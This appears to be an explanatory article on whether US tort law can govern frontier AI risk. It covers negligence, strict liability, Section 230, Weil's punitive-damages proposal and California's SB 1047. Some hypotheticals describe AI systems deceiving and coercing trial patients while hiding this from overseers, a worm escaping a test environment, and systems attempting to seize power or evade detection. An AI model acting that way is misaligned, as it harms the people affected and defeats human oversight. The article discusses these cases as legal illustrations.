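# Can courts govern dangerous AI? The debate over lawsuits as a safety tool

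## What courts can do about a dangerous product

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone else's wrongful conduct harms them. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. It applies to surgeons, drivers and soft-drink bottlers, and by default to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2024, lawyers, companies, officials and campaigners have argued over whether lawsuits can make those companies build safer systems.

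The argument mixes together three questions. They are whether courts can compensate people by making companies pay those they injure, whether the fear of paying can deter companies from being careless before anyone gets hurt, and whether courts can stop an activity by ordering a company to end it. Courts may be able to do one of these but not the others. For example, a settlement that compensates a bereaved family but leaves the product unchanged may not have deterred anyone.

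### The grounds for a claim

In an invented case, a woman called Hale asks a chatbot how to clean a stained shower. The chatbot recommends a mixture of bleach and an acidic descaler, the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and Hale loses $120,000 in hospital bills and wages. Before she can sue the company behind the chatbot, her lawyer has to pick a legal ground.

The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is negligent. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what Hale would have to prove: that the company owed her a duty, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the company could have foreseen that sort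 of injury. The court compares the company's conduct with a standard of care, the caution a reasonable company would have taken. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence. If every rival tests its chatbot for dangerous household advice and this company does not, Hale's case looks much stronger.

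Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone is careful, and if it is not in common use. *Strict Liability*, a set of course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, describes a farmer who burns off straw. He takes every reasonable precaution, but such fires still escape about one time in ten, and this one reaches his neighbour's land. If a court classes the burning as abnormally dangerous, he must pay for the damage. A chatbot that gives millions of people cleaning tips would probably not qualify, because its use is common. Building a frontier model might, since only a handful of firms do it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably accept that argument, but they add that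 courts rarely add activities to the list.

The third ground, product liability, makes a maker responsible for a defective product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline crack. The crack is a manufacturing defect, a departure from the blueprint, so the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is in the blueprint itself, and most courts weigh the design's benefits against its risks. The third kind of defect is a missing warning, which courts judge by reasonableness. Hale could claim a design defect or a missing warning, but she would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) found that courts most often decided that software outside a physical device was not one. Sharkey would have courts look at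 the scale of the danger instead. She notes that judges have expanded this law before. Until the early twentieth century, an injured driver could not sue a carmaker without having a contract with it, but courts dropped that requirement in response to the automobile.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Blocking a highway is a simple example. Officials have traditionally brought these cases, so the doctrine is poorly suited to one woman's lung injury, though a state might use it if a chatbot gave the same advice to thousands of people. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Kendrick counts more than 3,000 opioid suits based on public nuisance and traces the tobacco industry's $246 billion in settlements to the same doctrine.

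All of these can end in an award of money. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. If a neighbour keeps dumping rubble on a shared driveway, an order to stop matters more than compensation for one load. Hale might ask a judge to bar the chatbot from giving advice on mixing chemicals. Someone who fears a future injury has a harder time, because a plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake that the court can remedy. Attempts to halt AI development outright face this difficulty, including the suit that a coalition of nonprofits brought in November 2026.

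### From complaint to appeal

Hale's lawyer files a complaint, which sets out the allegations and the relief she wants. A federal court can hear the case because she and the company come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Complaints are generally open to the public, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The filing is the first point at which the company might change something, because blocking one recipe for chlorine gas costs very little and a journalist may already be reading the complaint.

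The company has 21 days to answer, and it can file a motion to dismiss first. In that motion, it argues that the claims would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true, for example because Hale lacks standing or the law doesn't recognise her claim. Litigation against OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University was at this stage in late 2026. Victims' families and survivors allege that ChatGPT was partly to blame. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported on 21 October that the company had asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked for dismissal again.

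If Hale's judge grants the motion, the company learns that it can carry on. If the judge denies it, nobody has proved anything yet, but the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Hale's lawyers can then ask whether an engineer flagged the bleach problem in March and who decided to ship anyway. The prospect of a suit can also bring out safety information. Sharkey argues that product liability pushes manufacturers to test their products, monitor them after sale and disclose what they find, and she cites the Supreme Court's observation that suits over medicines "uncover unknown drug hazards". Van der Merwe and colleagues warn, however, that a company afraid that its files will be used against it may stop investigating risks or stop recording them. Evidence from discovery also may not reach the public, because journalists cannot attend the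 depositions where witnesses testify under oath, and the evidence is not automatically part of the trial record.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the facts are not in real dispute and the law clearly favours one side. OpenAI won this way in Georgia in May 2025, against a radio host who said ChatGPT had defamed him. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and on OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false statements. The decision gives companies a reason to work on accuracy, but also to add disclaimers, which cost less.

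Most cases end before trial, many in a settlement. If Hale settles, the company pays and perhaps promises to change the chatbot. The terms often stay secret, and a settlement sets no precedent, so other companies learn little from it about what reasonable care requires. The prospect of years in litigation can still frighten them, which van der Merwe and colleagues count as an incentive in its own right.

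At trial Hale must convince a jury that her account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jury can award compensatory damages for her loss and, if the company behaved especially badly, punitive damages as well. Lawyers can also use a verdict to estimate what similar claims may be worth. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for allegedly addictive features that had distressed a child. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) calls that verdict a landmark.

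Either side may appeal. U.S. Courts' *Appeals* explains that the loser must show the trial court made an error, and that a panel of three judges decides. Lower courts must follow an appeal court's reading of the law, so an appeal ruling in Hale's case could change the conduct of companies she never sued. An appeal court could also overturn a judgment in her favor. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million public nuisance judgment over opioids by five votes to one. The Heritage Foundation's *Using Public Nuisance Law to “Solve” the Opioid Crisis* welcomed the result.

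### Rules before the harm, liability after it

The court in Hale's case acts after she has breathed the gas. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, by demanding a licence, requiring tests before release, or sending inspectors. The United States uses both approaches for medicines, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale and patients can sue over it afterwards.

The standard economic account of why one might want both comes from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident would do harm *h*. Society is best off when the company picks the *x* that minimises

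*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only lawsuits minimises something else. It may escape suit, so let *q* be the chance that a victim sues. It cannot pay out more than its assets, *y*. So it minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

In a hypothetical case, an accident would do $50 billion of harm, the company has $10 billion in assets, and the chance of a lawsuit is one half. The company then behaves as though the accident would cost it $5 billion, a tenth of the harm.

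Regulation has a different flaw in the model. The regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard, suited to the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. When regulation and liability are combined, each helps make up for the other's flaw. Every company has to meet the standard, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous ones to exceed it, so the regulator can usually set the standard lower than it would without liability.

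People often cite Shavell's case for combining liability and regulation without mentioning its conditions. Shavell shows that if victims are unlikely enough to sue, or companies have few enough assets, no company does more than the standard requires and liability adds nothing to regulation. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability alone is best. The case for using both applies between these extremes. Hale's injury is close to the conditions that favour liability, since the company can easily pay her and she knows what hurt her. Someone whose bank password a criminal stole with an AI system's help may never find out that AI was involved, so a lawsuit is unlikely. And if a catastrophe would already bankrupt the developer, it would lose no more from a larger one. The model therefore tends to favour regulation for the risks that worry AI safety researchers most.

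Shavell's companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), adds administrative cost to the comparison. Writing about AI, Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that courts can judge each case on its facts while a rulebook goes out of date, and that courts spread across fifty states are harder to lobby than one agency. But liability works through a company's own estimate of its risks, so the developer most eager to release a model may be the one most wrong about its safety. They would choose regulation if they could have only one. Sharkey is more favorable to lawsuits, but she too wants review before release, and treats suits as a way to get safety information to regulators while they work out what to require.

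### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two defences recur in American cases about online services and AI. One is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what others post. If a man lies about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but generally not Meta. The protection covers information from "another information content provider", and the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

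To decide who created content such as the advice about bleach, many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made it unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. The site was protected for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for a search system designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. One view is that a chatbot composes its own sentences, so its maker has no protection. The other is that it only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine does.

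The first view looks stronger at present, though no court has settled the matter. Character.AI, the chatbot company in Garcia v. Character Technologies, did not raise Section 230, and an expert told Fortune (2025) that the company was in effect recognising that the defence is probably not valid for chatbots. Two rulings by one judge on 24 March 2026, both about stock frauds advertised on Facebook, show where Section 230's protection may end. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge dismissed the suit accusing Meta of amplifying the advertisements by algorithm. The suit accusing Meta of helping to write them with generative AI survived the March ruling, but its plaintiffs had lost by June, even though Section 230 did not protect Meta. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the March ruling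 on AI-written advertisements took the allegations as true and binds no other court.

When Section 230 protects a defendant matters as much as what it covers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, their running coverage on the site Techdirt, object that the statute's whole value lay in ending bad cases early, before the defendant has paid for years of litigation.

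The other defence is the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish speech. A court judgment is an act of government, so a company can argue that making it pay for a chatbot's words penalises speech. This defence conflicts with the Section 230 one, because insisting that the words came from others strengthens a company's Section 230 argument but weakens its claim that they are its own protected expression. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes a ruling of 5 August 2026 that complicates this trade-off. A federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds because he saw the feeds as the users' speech and not the platforms'. In the Florida State litigation, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court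 the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit.

### Who argues for lawsuits and who against

Sharkey is among the strongest academic advocates of suits against AI companies, and van der Merwe and colleagues support such suits in a secondary role. Engstrom and Rabin (2020), who studied tobacco and opioids, conclude that litigation complements regulation and can sometimes set it in motion. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning From Section 230* opposes any reading of that statute that would shield AI companies from liability for harm caused by their own systems' output. Injured users, bereaved families and some state attorneys general are on the same side as plaintiffs. On the other side are the companies as defendants, and business and conservative groups whose objections mostly predate AI. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Waking the Litigation Monster* (2019) criticises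 the spread of public nuisance beyond its origins in blocked roads and diverted streams. The Heritage Foundation wants elected branches, not judges, to solve social crises, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) opposes the use of nuisance law to police speech. The libertarian magazine Reason fits neither side neatly. Its writer fears that a blanket denial of Section 230 protection to AI companies would stifle innovation, and would rather let the courts work out the details.

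## The 2024 proposal to make AI companies pay for risk as well as harm

In Shavell's model, lawsuits are weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In January 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If an AI system causes a small accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, Weil would have the court charge the company for the accident and also for the catastrophe it risked, in proportion to how likely that catastrophe was. The company would owe the extra money as punitive damages while it was still solvent and the courts were still open.

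Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* brought the idea to a general audience on 7 February 2024. The article began with a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that it was "a real weird thing" that AI was not a government project. Most proposals at the time would have made companies test large models for dangerous behaviour. Lawsuits could use the existing courts, whereas governments would have had to build new institutions to oversee the tests. They would also have had to stop companies from capturing those institutions, at a time when lobbying by AI-related companies had risen 185 per cent in a year.

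### What negligence leaves out

Weil wants to change the law in two main ways, and the first concerns negligence. He uses a car accident to explain the problem in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine later that year. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't ask whether he needed such a large vehicle, or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a company ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. So if OpenAI tested GPT-5 in all the standard ways and someone still tricked the model into running a massive internet scam, OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing. Weil thinks this is likely even if OpenAI's engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

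Existing law may reach further than that. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages property around the world. A victim could argue that the containment was careless without having to show that the company should never have built the model. The gap in negligence law is therefore narrower than the SUV example suggests. Negligence law doesn't cover a company that takes every known precaution with a system that nobody knows how to make safe. Product liability has the same gap, because someone who alleges a design defect has to show a reasonable alternative design, and there may not be one, as Weil pointed out in episode *28* (2024) of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

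Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful. Weil wants courts to apply this rule to the training and release of powerful, poorly understood AI systems by treating them as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. He told AXRP that if a company thought a release carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better safety tools. Negligence law gives the company little reason to wait, since courts don't usually count refraining from an activity as a precaution. Weil considers his proposed change fairly modest as legal doctrine, but he doesn't expect courts to make it by default, because they don't yet accept the view of AI risk it depends on.

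A smaller rule that would also need attention is the requirement that harm be foreseeable, which courts can read narrowly or broadly. A developer can foresee that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might hurt someone, but it probably can't foresee the details. Weil wants the broad reading but admits that courts may not apply it consistently.

The other rule is that, in almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of a victim's life to the victim. Relatives can sue only for what they lost, and the estate only for what the victim went through before dying. Weil notes that, taken literally, this would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero, since there would be no hospital bills and no surviving relatives. He doesn't think a court would go that far, but he worries that the law would undervalue deaths caused by AI in general, and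 he thinks fixing this would take a statute.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Strict liability still depends on the company being able to pay. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, enough for about a thousand deaths. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil replied that this could not deter the worst catastrophes, because nobody can sue over human extinction and a smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the company.

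Weil's second change would make companies pay punitive damages for risking a catastrophe, even if the harm that occurred was much smaller. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. The patients fall ill and sue. Weil gave figures for this case in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in August 2024. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Deterring the company matters more than who gets the money, and Weil's original paper discusses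 diverting part of it into an AI safety fund.

The $2 billion is enough only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million when it decided to release the system. So the less likely the accident was, the larger the award has to be.

A hypothetical company is about to release a model that has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident with $100 million of harm, and a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster with $10 trillion of harm. The company can pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident plus $1 billion from the disaster, or $1.01 billion in total. Under ordinary liability, if every victim sues and wins, the company expects to pay $10 million for the accident but only another $10 million for the disaster, because it would run out of money. The total of $20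 million is about a fiftieth of the expected harm.

The missing $990 million has to come from the accident, which happens only one time in ten. When it does happen, punitive damages must therefore be ten times $990 million, or $9.9 billion. In general the award is

*q(H − y) / p*,

where *q* is the chance of the disaster, *H* is the harm it would do, *y* is the most the company can pay and *p* is the chance of the smaller accident. If only *q* changes, the results are as follows.

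| Chance of the disaster | Punitive damages for the $100m accident | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $99bn | 990 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9.9bn | 99 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $990m | 9.9 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $99m | about 1 to 1 |

The company, the accident and the victims are the same in every row. A jury would have to decide which row applied to a disaster that had never happened.

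Weil's own formula has an extra part. The punitive award to a particular plaintiff is

*N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*.

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, $990 million in the example. *C_P* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm expected from the release. If one plaintiff suffered the whole $100 million loss, *C_P* is $100 million and *C_T* is $10 million, so the first two parts of the formula again give $9.9 billion. *E_P* measures how far precautions against this accident would also have reduced the risk of the disaster. If halving the risk of the accident would also halve the risk of the disaster, *E_P* is 1. If it would cut the risk of the disaster by only 10 per cent, *E_P* is 0.2. *E_A* is the average of the same measure across all the smaller accidents. The formula therefore puts most of the punitive damages on accidents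 that share a cause with the disaster.

Without the formula's last term, a company could save money by preventing the small accidents that were cheapest to prevent. Weil gives this term heavy weight because he accepts that firms might eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. But the formula applies only after an accident has happened. If a developer trained its system never to deceive trial patients but left the underlying problem alone, no patient would sue and no jury would apply the formula.

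### How a jury would find the number

Weil expects each side to call experts, who would disagree about how close the accident came to being a catastrophe. He told AXRP that juries don't need to judge this perfectly. A company deciding whether to release a model responds to what it expects to pay, so he thinks rough estimates would do as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

Juries would struggle to estimate this risk accurately, since honest estimates can differ a hundredfold. Suppose the true chance of disaster in the example is 1 in 1,000,000, and half of all juries get this right while the other half find 1 in 10,000. The average award is then about $5 billion, roughly fifty times what it should be, because the large awards dominate the average. A company facing those juries might abandon a release that was well worth the risk.

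Weil also answers that every policy has this problem. A regulator deciding how strict to be must also form some view of the danger, and must do so before the system has failed and shown what can go wrong. Weil is right that the jury has more information, but the regulator can often manage with less precision. A laboratory should keep a computer worm inside its test environment whether the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, whereas the award in the example would fall from $9.9 billion to $99 million.

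The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a scheme that would leave juries less discretion. The court would go through a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and damages would rise by a set formula with each item the accident matched. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary to him, and that many of the items, such as whether a system improves itself, don't have a yes-or-no answer. He would welcome a better formula, which he said a legislature could require juries to use, but he didn't think anyone had one yet.

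The US Constitution may rule out the larger awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, and that one to one might be the limit where compensation is already substantial. Weil's clinical trial award has a ratio of 200 to one. In the worked example, a limit of nine to one would hold punitive damages to $900 million, which would fully cover a disaster risk of about 1 in 110,000. A company would pay nothing extra for a riskier release, so the limit would weaken the proposal most where deterrence matters most. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and almost all of the $9.9 billion in the example is for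 risk to such people.

State law also usually requires a plaintiff to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages. A company that took every known precaution would have been neither malicious nor reckless. Weil thinks this requirement misses the purpose of punitive damages, which he sees as making up for cases where compensation alone deters too little. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts didn't follow it. Weil doesn't expect to do better, because "they're much more prestigious people than I am". He would prefer a statute, which could remove the malice requirement and warn companies in advance what they might owe. That warning could address one of the Supreme Court's concerns, fair notice. But a statute could not overrule the Court on what due process allows, so the limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would remain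 a problem.

### The role of insurers

Liability does little to change the behaviour of a company that thinks a disaster is impossible. Weil gave AXRP the example of Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not really believe that AI threatened human existence. Weil would therefore make developers buy liability insurance before they train or release an advanced system, and buy more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find a policy it could afford nor raise enough money from investors instead could not release the system. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so Weil expects it to be more cautious than the developer.

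The amount of insurance available would also determine which harms punitive damages have to cover. Weil would start by assuming that companies can't buy much insurance. If a company showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, compensation would cover harms up to $100 billion and punitive damages would cover the risk of larger ones. If only $10 billion were available, the punitive award in the worked example would rise slightly to $9.99 billion. The company would also owe $100 million in compensation, bringing the total to slightly more than it could pay, so an accident that did $100 million of harm would bankrupt it.

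Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically insist on a cap, and may find these risks impossible to cover because nobody knows how large they are and nothing so catastrophic has happened before. They also cite research questioning how much insurers monitor and change the behaviour of the companies they cover. If no insurer will write the policy, requiring one amounts to a ban for any company without huge reserves. Weil would accept that result, since he thinks a developer who can convince neither insurers nor investors should not release the system. But before each model's release, someone in government would still have to estimate the worst harm it could do, in order to set the amount of cover. Weil concedes that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

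Weil is less willing to follow the American law on nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability, so the public in effect bears the risk of damage above the cap. Van der Merwe and colleagues had cited the Act as a case of Congress shaping liability for a dangerous industry. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make companies careful. He also says that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system.

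### Disasters without a warning

The scheme depends on small accidents coming before large ones. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the most that anyone can insure. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks. In the worked example, there are 1,000 accidents for every disaster, and the disaster is 100 times what the company can pay, so the scheme works. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, there would be only ten accidents for every disaster, and the award would have to be $990 billion, nearly ten times what the company has.

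Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, leaving no smaller harms to sue over. Weil replied that a system might try to seize power too early and fail, or might care only about its immediate task and not mind getting caught. He added that a company that expects such accidents has a reason to be careful even if none happen. These replies make such warnings more plausible, but they don't show that there would be enough of them, and Weil said he didn't know. If warnings turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring approval before release, as with medicines.

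He accepts other limits too. In one of his examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous system in response. People hurt by that system could not plausibly sue Meta, even though publishing the model made their injury more likely. He also does not expect damages to deter a government that has taken over AI development, since officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

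### Whether liability should be central or secondary

In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote on the legal site Lawfare that tort law's role was "important, albeit subsidiary". They raised the problem of harms too large to pay for, and added that judges sometimes reduce liability they regard as "enormous" even when the company could pay. Weil replied to them in an August essay. His proposed punitive damages address the first problem, but the second makes those damages harder to win, because a judge who thinks it unfair to charge a company for an enormous harm it caused is unlikely to charge it for one that never occurred.

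They also worried that a developer gets only part of the benefit its models create, so if it had to pay for all of the harm, it might hold back a model that would leave society better off. Strict liability makes this more likely than negligence does. Weil thinks the government should reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of excusing companies from paying for harm. That would work in principle, but officials would have to judge which AI projects deserve the money, even though Weil has very little trust in their ability to judge which safety rules are worth having.

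Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Weil agrees that judges may move too slowly, and he wants legislation to set the rules before the first big case. Both sides therefore want a legislature to act, but they disagree about what it should enact. Weil would put a price on risk and let the company work out how to reduce it. His best argument is that regulations can require only the precautions someone has already thought of, while a company that pays for every accident has a reason to look for new ones. But the price has to be roughly right, which is doubtful for catastrophes because juries have difficulty setting it. The argument is much stronger for injuries that a company can afford to pay for, because juries already put a figure on those.

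AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (June 2025) makes a broader case against relying on courts. It appeared shortly after a judge allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. Its writer calls that suit "unquestionably warranted", but thinks it may be premature to make tort law a main regulatory tool while social norms about AI are still forming and the technology is poorly understood. Judges without technical training could unintentionally steer AI's development. Dozens of differing state laws would add to the confusion, and large companies could afford the lawyers to deal with them more easily than small ones. The writer would prefer that Congress set one national rule. Weil had already argued that ignorance about AI favours liability, because a legislature that writes safety rules has to know both how large the risks are and what to do about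 them. This answers the objection about expertise but leaves the problem of differing state laws unresolved.

Some critics who share Weil's fear of catastrophe still oppose strict liability. They doubt the comparison with dynamite, because everyone has seen what explosives do and agrees they are dangerous, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. They also think it unfair to make a developer pay when it has done everything possible and no one could have guaranteed the model's behaviour. They would keep liability based on fault but make the company prove that it was careful, as airlines must after some accidents. Defenders of strict liability reply that someone has to bear the cost, and that leaving it with the injured person is more unfair. They add that even with the burden of proof reversed, someone with a broken leg and $50,000 in losses could not afford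 to fight over whether a complex AI system was at fault, so the company may in practice pay nothing for injuries of that size.

A later proposal, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI companies share responsibility for whatever a rival could not pay after a catastrophe. Each company would then have a reason to share its safety research with the others and to press them to be careful. The proposal has an advantage over Weil's plan because no jury would have to guess at a disaster that never happened. But ten companies with $100 billion each could still pay only a tenth of the damages from a $10 trillion disaster, and they would pay only after it had happened.

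No American court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's punitive damages as of late 2026. He told AXRP in April 2024 that he was discussing parts of his proposal with state legislators, but that many of them were afraid to cross the technology lobby and that legislatures almost never pass laws that make it easier to sue. Strict liability has attracted more interest than the punitive damages. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, was before a state Senate committee when AI Frontiers described it in June 2025. It would let injured people who were not users of an AI system sue even a careful developer if the system's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human. AI Frontiers did not mention any charge for the risk of disasters that did not happen. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, did not impose strict liability. Weil thinks his chances would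 improve if politicians began to consider banning or pausing AI development, because making companies pay would then look like the milder choice.

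## California's SB 1047 and the claim that liability chills innovation

SB 1047 would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It addressed "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage to infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

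Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about who could sue a developer, whether someone had to be hurt first, and how much the developer could lose. Opponents said the bill would chill innovation, meaning that companies would abandon useful work or move it elsewhere for fear of being sued.

### Who could sue, and when

SB 1047 gave California's Attorney General the power to sue under it. No version of the bill created a private right of action, which would have let injured people do the same. Someone hurt by a model could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, because the bill left existing law in place.

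As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. Even if nobody had been hurt, a court could fine the developer up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. But most injunctions, including an order to delete the model, required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

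The 3 July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, let the Attorney General choose whether to sue, but a developer could owe a penalty without having harmed anyone. As amended in August, the text that Newsom vetoed, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, allowed a developer to be fined for unsafe practices only if there was death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to the public. It no longer required any of these for an injunction.

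In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $100 million on computing power for a model and skips the safety tests it promised to run. An employee reports this before anything goes wrong. Under the July version, the state could have asked for a penalty of up to $10 million once the penalties took effect in 2026. Under the final version, unless the model posed an imminent threat, the state could only have asked a judge to order the tests. If someone then used the model for a cyberattack that caused $600 million in damage, the maximum penalty for a first violation would still have been $10 million, but the state could also have sued for damages. The developer would therefore have worried mainly about damages, which it could in principle already owe under negligence law.

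To win, the state would often have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The final bill listed factors that a court should consider, none of them conclusive: how good the developer's written safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### What companies, investors and academics said

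In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked for the bill to rely more on liability, arguing that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions worked. The company's own safety policy had taken months to draft, with its chief executive involved, and was still ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it. Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state could act before any harm occurred only if a protocol was missing or misleading or a catastrophe was imminent. A developer whose poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if a customer had set it in motion.

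In its letter, Anthropic said it thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, because they can train a model to refuse. Courts don't blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack using its laptop, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent this. Anthropic's position was a substantial concession, since the company would itself have faced such claims. Anthropic also saw an advantage in letting people who doubted the danger skip the precautions "at their own peril". That doesn't work when a catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay, which is the problem Weil's punitive damages were meant to solve.

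The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill created new liability. It argued that software developers faced little risk under existing law, because contracts usually govern the use of software and block negligence claims for purely financial loss. That rule would rarely have protected developers from claims over the harms the bill addressed, since the victims of a biological weapon have no contract with the developer and their losses are not just financial. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written in support of the bill, says that developers already had to take reasonable care and that SB 1047 only made the duty clearer. That is mostly right about the duty but understates the change in enforcement. The Attorney General could have sued without waiting for a victim to do so, and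 developers could not have used contracts to pass the liability to their customers.

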